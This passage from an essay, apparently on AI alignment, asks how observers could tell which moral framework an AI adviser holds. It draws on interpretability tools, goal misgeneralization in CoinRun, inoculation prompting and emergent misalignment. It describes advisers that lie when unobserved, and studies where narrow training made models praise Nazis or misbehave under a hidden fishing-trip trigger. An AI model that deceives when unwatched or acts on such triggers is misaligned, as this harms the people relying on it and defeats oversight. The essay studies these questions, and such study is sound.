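Removing a representation from a case where it naturally occurs would be more informative. Suppose a researcher has found separate directions for "this is a lie", "the client will believe something false" and "someone may find out". The researcher could suppress just the third during an ordinary consultation. Only an approval-based adviser should then become less honest. This might succeed where new cases could not, because the researcher would no longer have to convince a suspicious adviser that nobody is watching. But the test fails if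 the directions are wrong, or if the altered activations are so unnatural that the adviser's response reveals nothing about its usual conduct.

Interventions might even distinguish some frameworks that agree on every verdict, which no series of consultations could do. One adviser might rule out lies before considering outcomes. A consequentialist adviser that gives the same verdicts might predict the outcome of every option, including "that I lie now", and then rank them. If the researcher disabled the ranking, the first adviser would still refuse to lie and the second might not.

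But the order of computation is distinct from the framework. A machine could use a consequentialized theory only to calculate verdicts, as Seth Lazar does. Many mechanisms will also fit both descriptions equally well. If a network lowers an option's score by a fixed amount whenever the option involves lying, one philosopher can call this a constraint on action and another a dislike of outcomes that contain one's own lies. Kripke's sceptic would go further and ask what makes this a mechanism for honesty rather than quonesty.

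Current tools for reading a model's activations may also be less useful than they look. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behavior by language models and tested explanations of it by editing the prompts. They asked AI agents to predict what each edit would do. Agents given tools for reading the model's activations did no better than those that had only read the transcript. The study wasn't specifically about moral behavior, but the observer should apply the same test and check whether internal evidence about an adviser's framework helps to predict what the adviser does when the case changes.

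### Training that fits two goals

Even complete knowledge of the training data and reward can leave an agent's goal open, although training history seems a more direct route to its values, especially if the agent is a machine whose developers chose both. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows this with an agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

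This kind of failure is called *goal misgeneralization*. The agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward in every training level. The researchers knew that the reward was for the coin, but this did not help predict which goal the agent would learn.

A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that the result is easy to misread. An agent trained in the standard way got the relocated coin in 59 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The researchers thought the trained agent's small advantage might come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, so its success rate may not show that it had learned to seek the coin.

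Varying the cases helps in training as it does in observation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a repeat of the experiment in which the coin could be anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training. The agent went on to find coins anywhere in the level. A little variation was enough here, but the researchers knew which two goals to separate. Someone training an adviser would have to recognize approval as a possible goal before knowing to include cases where honesty earns disapproval.

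Training history may help distinguish frameworks that fit the observed conduct equally well. Suppose developers train an adviser on ratings from human reviewers, who penalize every lie they notice. If the reviewers sometimes miss a lie that pleases the client, an honest adviser will get lower ratings than one that seeks approval. The approval-based framework then fits the training better, and an observer who knows this should be more worried that the adviser has it, however honest the adviser has been so far.

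### The same conduct with different reasons

Developers can also tell a model why the conduct is right. *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's account of how it trains its Claude models, claims that the reasons in such training data matter more than the actions. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tested a small version of this idea in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They trained a small model on solutions to math problems with the final answer in a box, to see whether it would also box its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. In some versions, they put a sentence before each solution.

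| Training data | Answers boxed on non-math questions |
|---|---|
| Boxed solutions only | 10.3% |
| With a neutral sentence about the question belonging to a larger set | 62.5% |
| With "I always put my final answer in" a box | 94.5% |
| The same, but with no training on the boxed answer itself | 97.4% |

The boxed solutions were compatible with "box math answers" and "box all answers". The model mostly learned the first rule without the sentence about boxing and the second rule with it, so the stated policy determined how the model generalized. This may be partly because the model learned to write the sentence and then acted consistently with it, as Carla may have done after giving her reason for telling the truth. But the neutral sentence doesn't mention boxes and still had a large effect, which de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain. Other irrelevant sentences raised the boxing rate to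 between 21.5 and 62.5 percent. Someone who had only read the training data would be unlikely to have predicted this.

A general policy about boxes is barely a reason, but the same researchers also tested something closer to a moral one. They trained models on advice about food, clothing, pests and pets. One version gave the animals' suffering as the reason for its recommendations, and another made the same recommendations but replaced most of these explanations with practical ones. On 200 new prompts, the models trained with the moral explanations showed more concern for animals. This is nearly the experiment the observer would want, since only the reasons for the recommended conduct differed. However, another model scored the answers by how much concern they expressed. A model trained to write about suffering will probably score well on this measure, whether or not it would recommend anything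 different.

#### When the reason excuses the conduct

A reason can also limit what a model learns from an example. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When the researchers added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the same training examples and removed it after training, the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When they used an instruction about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish without capitals. The training answers were identical each time. Tan and colleagues suggest that when an instruction accounts for a habit, the model can produce it with less change to its general behavior.

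The most striking examples concern *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave much more widely. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this with models trained to write insecure code for users who hadn't asked for it. The models went on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Other models were trained on the same code, but with examples in which users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security, and these models didn't seem to become misaligned.

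Giving a teacher the flawed code she has requested is a different act from slipping it to someone who trusts you, even if every character is the same. A conduct record includes the situation, so this isn't quite a case of the same conduct with different reasons, and an observer with a full record would also have noticed the difference. The experiment is still important because it shows that a model's values can depend on more than the answers it has practised.

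The models were also less benign than they seemed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-4.1 on the insecure code with a legitimate stated purpose and again found almost no misalignment on standard questions. When they put the same questions inside a request for class materials, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without that request. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4o, at 0.3 percent, so it may not be general. But in GPT-4.1, the stated purpose seems to have both excused the original code and become a condition under which the model misbehaves.

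### From what was taught to what was learned

An agent's training is evidence of what it values, since adding one sentence to the training data can raise the rate of a behavior from 10 to 95 percent. But this evidence is weaker than it may appear, because data can teach a trait even when a person reading all of it would find no mention of that trait. Anthropic describes experiments in which a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of a particular animal, produces sequences of numbers. The researchers remove any explicit reference to the trait and train a copy of the original model on what remains, and the copy comes to prefer that animal.

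Models can also learn more than their examples state. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained models on the reactions of an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. Models whose examples reflected a belief that one is worthless were roughly 7 to 15 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained on the opposite belief. The shift in belief also appeared when the models took on other roles, at 44 to 88 percent of its size in the training setting. Training an adviser on honest but visibly nervous answers might similarly teach it to fear being caught, even if nobody intended this.

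Later training can undo what earlier training taught. De la Fuente and Conmy found that further training on harmless, unrelated examples could erase a behavior that developers had deliberately instilled, without making the model less capable. An observer who knew only about the first stage would credit the model with values it no longer acted on. Upbringing is similarly uncertain evidence of a person's values, since many people leave the religion they were raised in.

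Training history may be most useful for choosing which cases to test. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip. This behavior is very like quonesty, and an observer would probably never think to test fishing without seeing the recipes, which would make it the first thing to try.

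None of this helps confirm which of two frameworks a model has learned if both give the same verdict in every case. A developer could train one adviser on a set of verdicts with Kantian explanations and another on the same verdicts with explanations based on ranking outcomes. If the two advisers later disagreed about a case, at least one of them would have failed to learn the framework it was taught. If they never disagreed, their different training would be some reason to think they were honest for different reasons, as with two people from different religions who behave alike, but their conduct could not confirm it.
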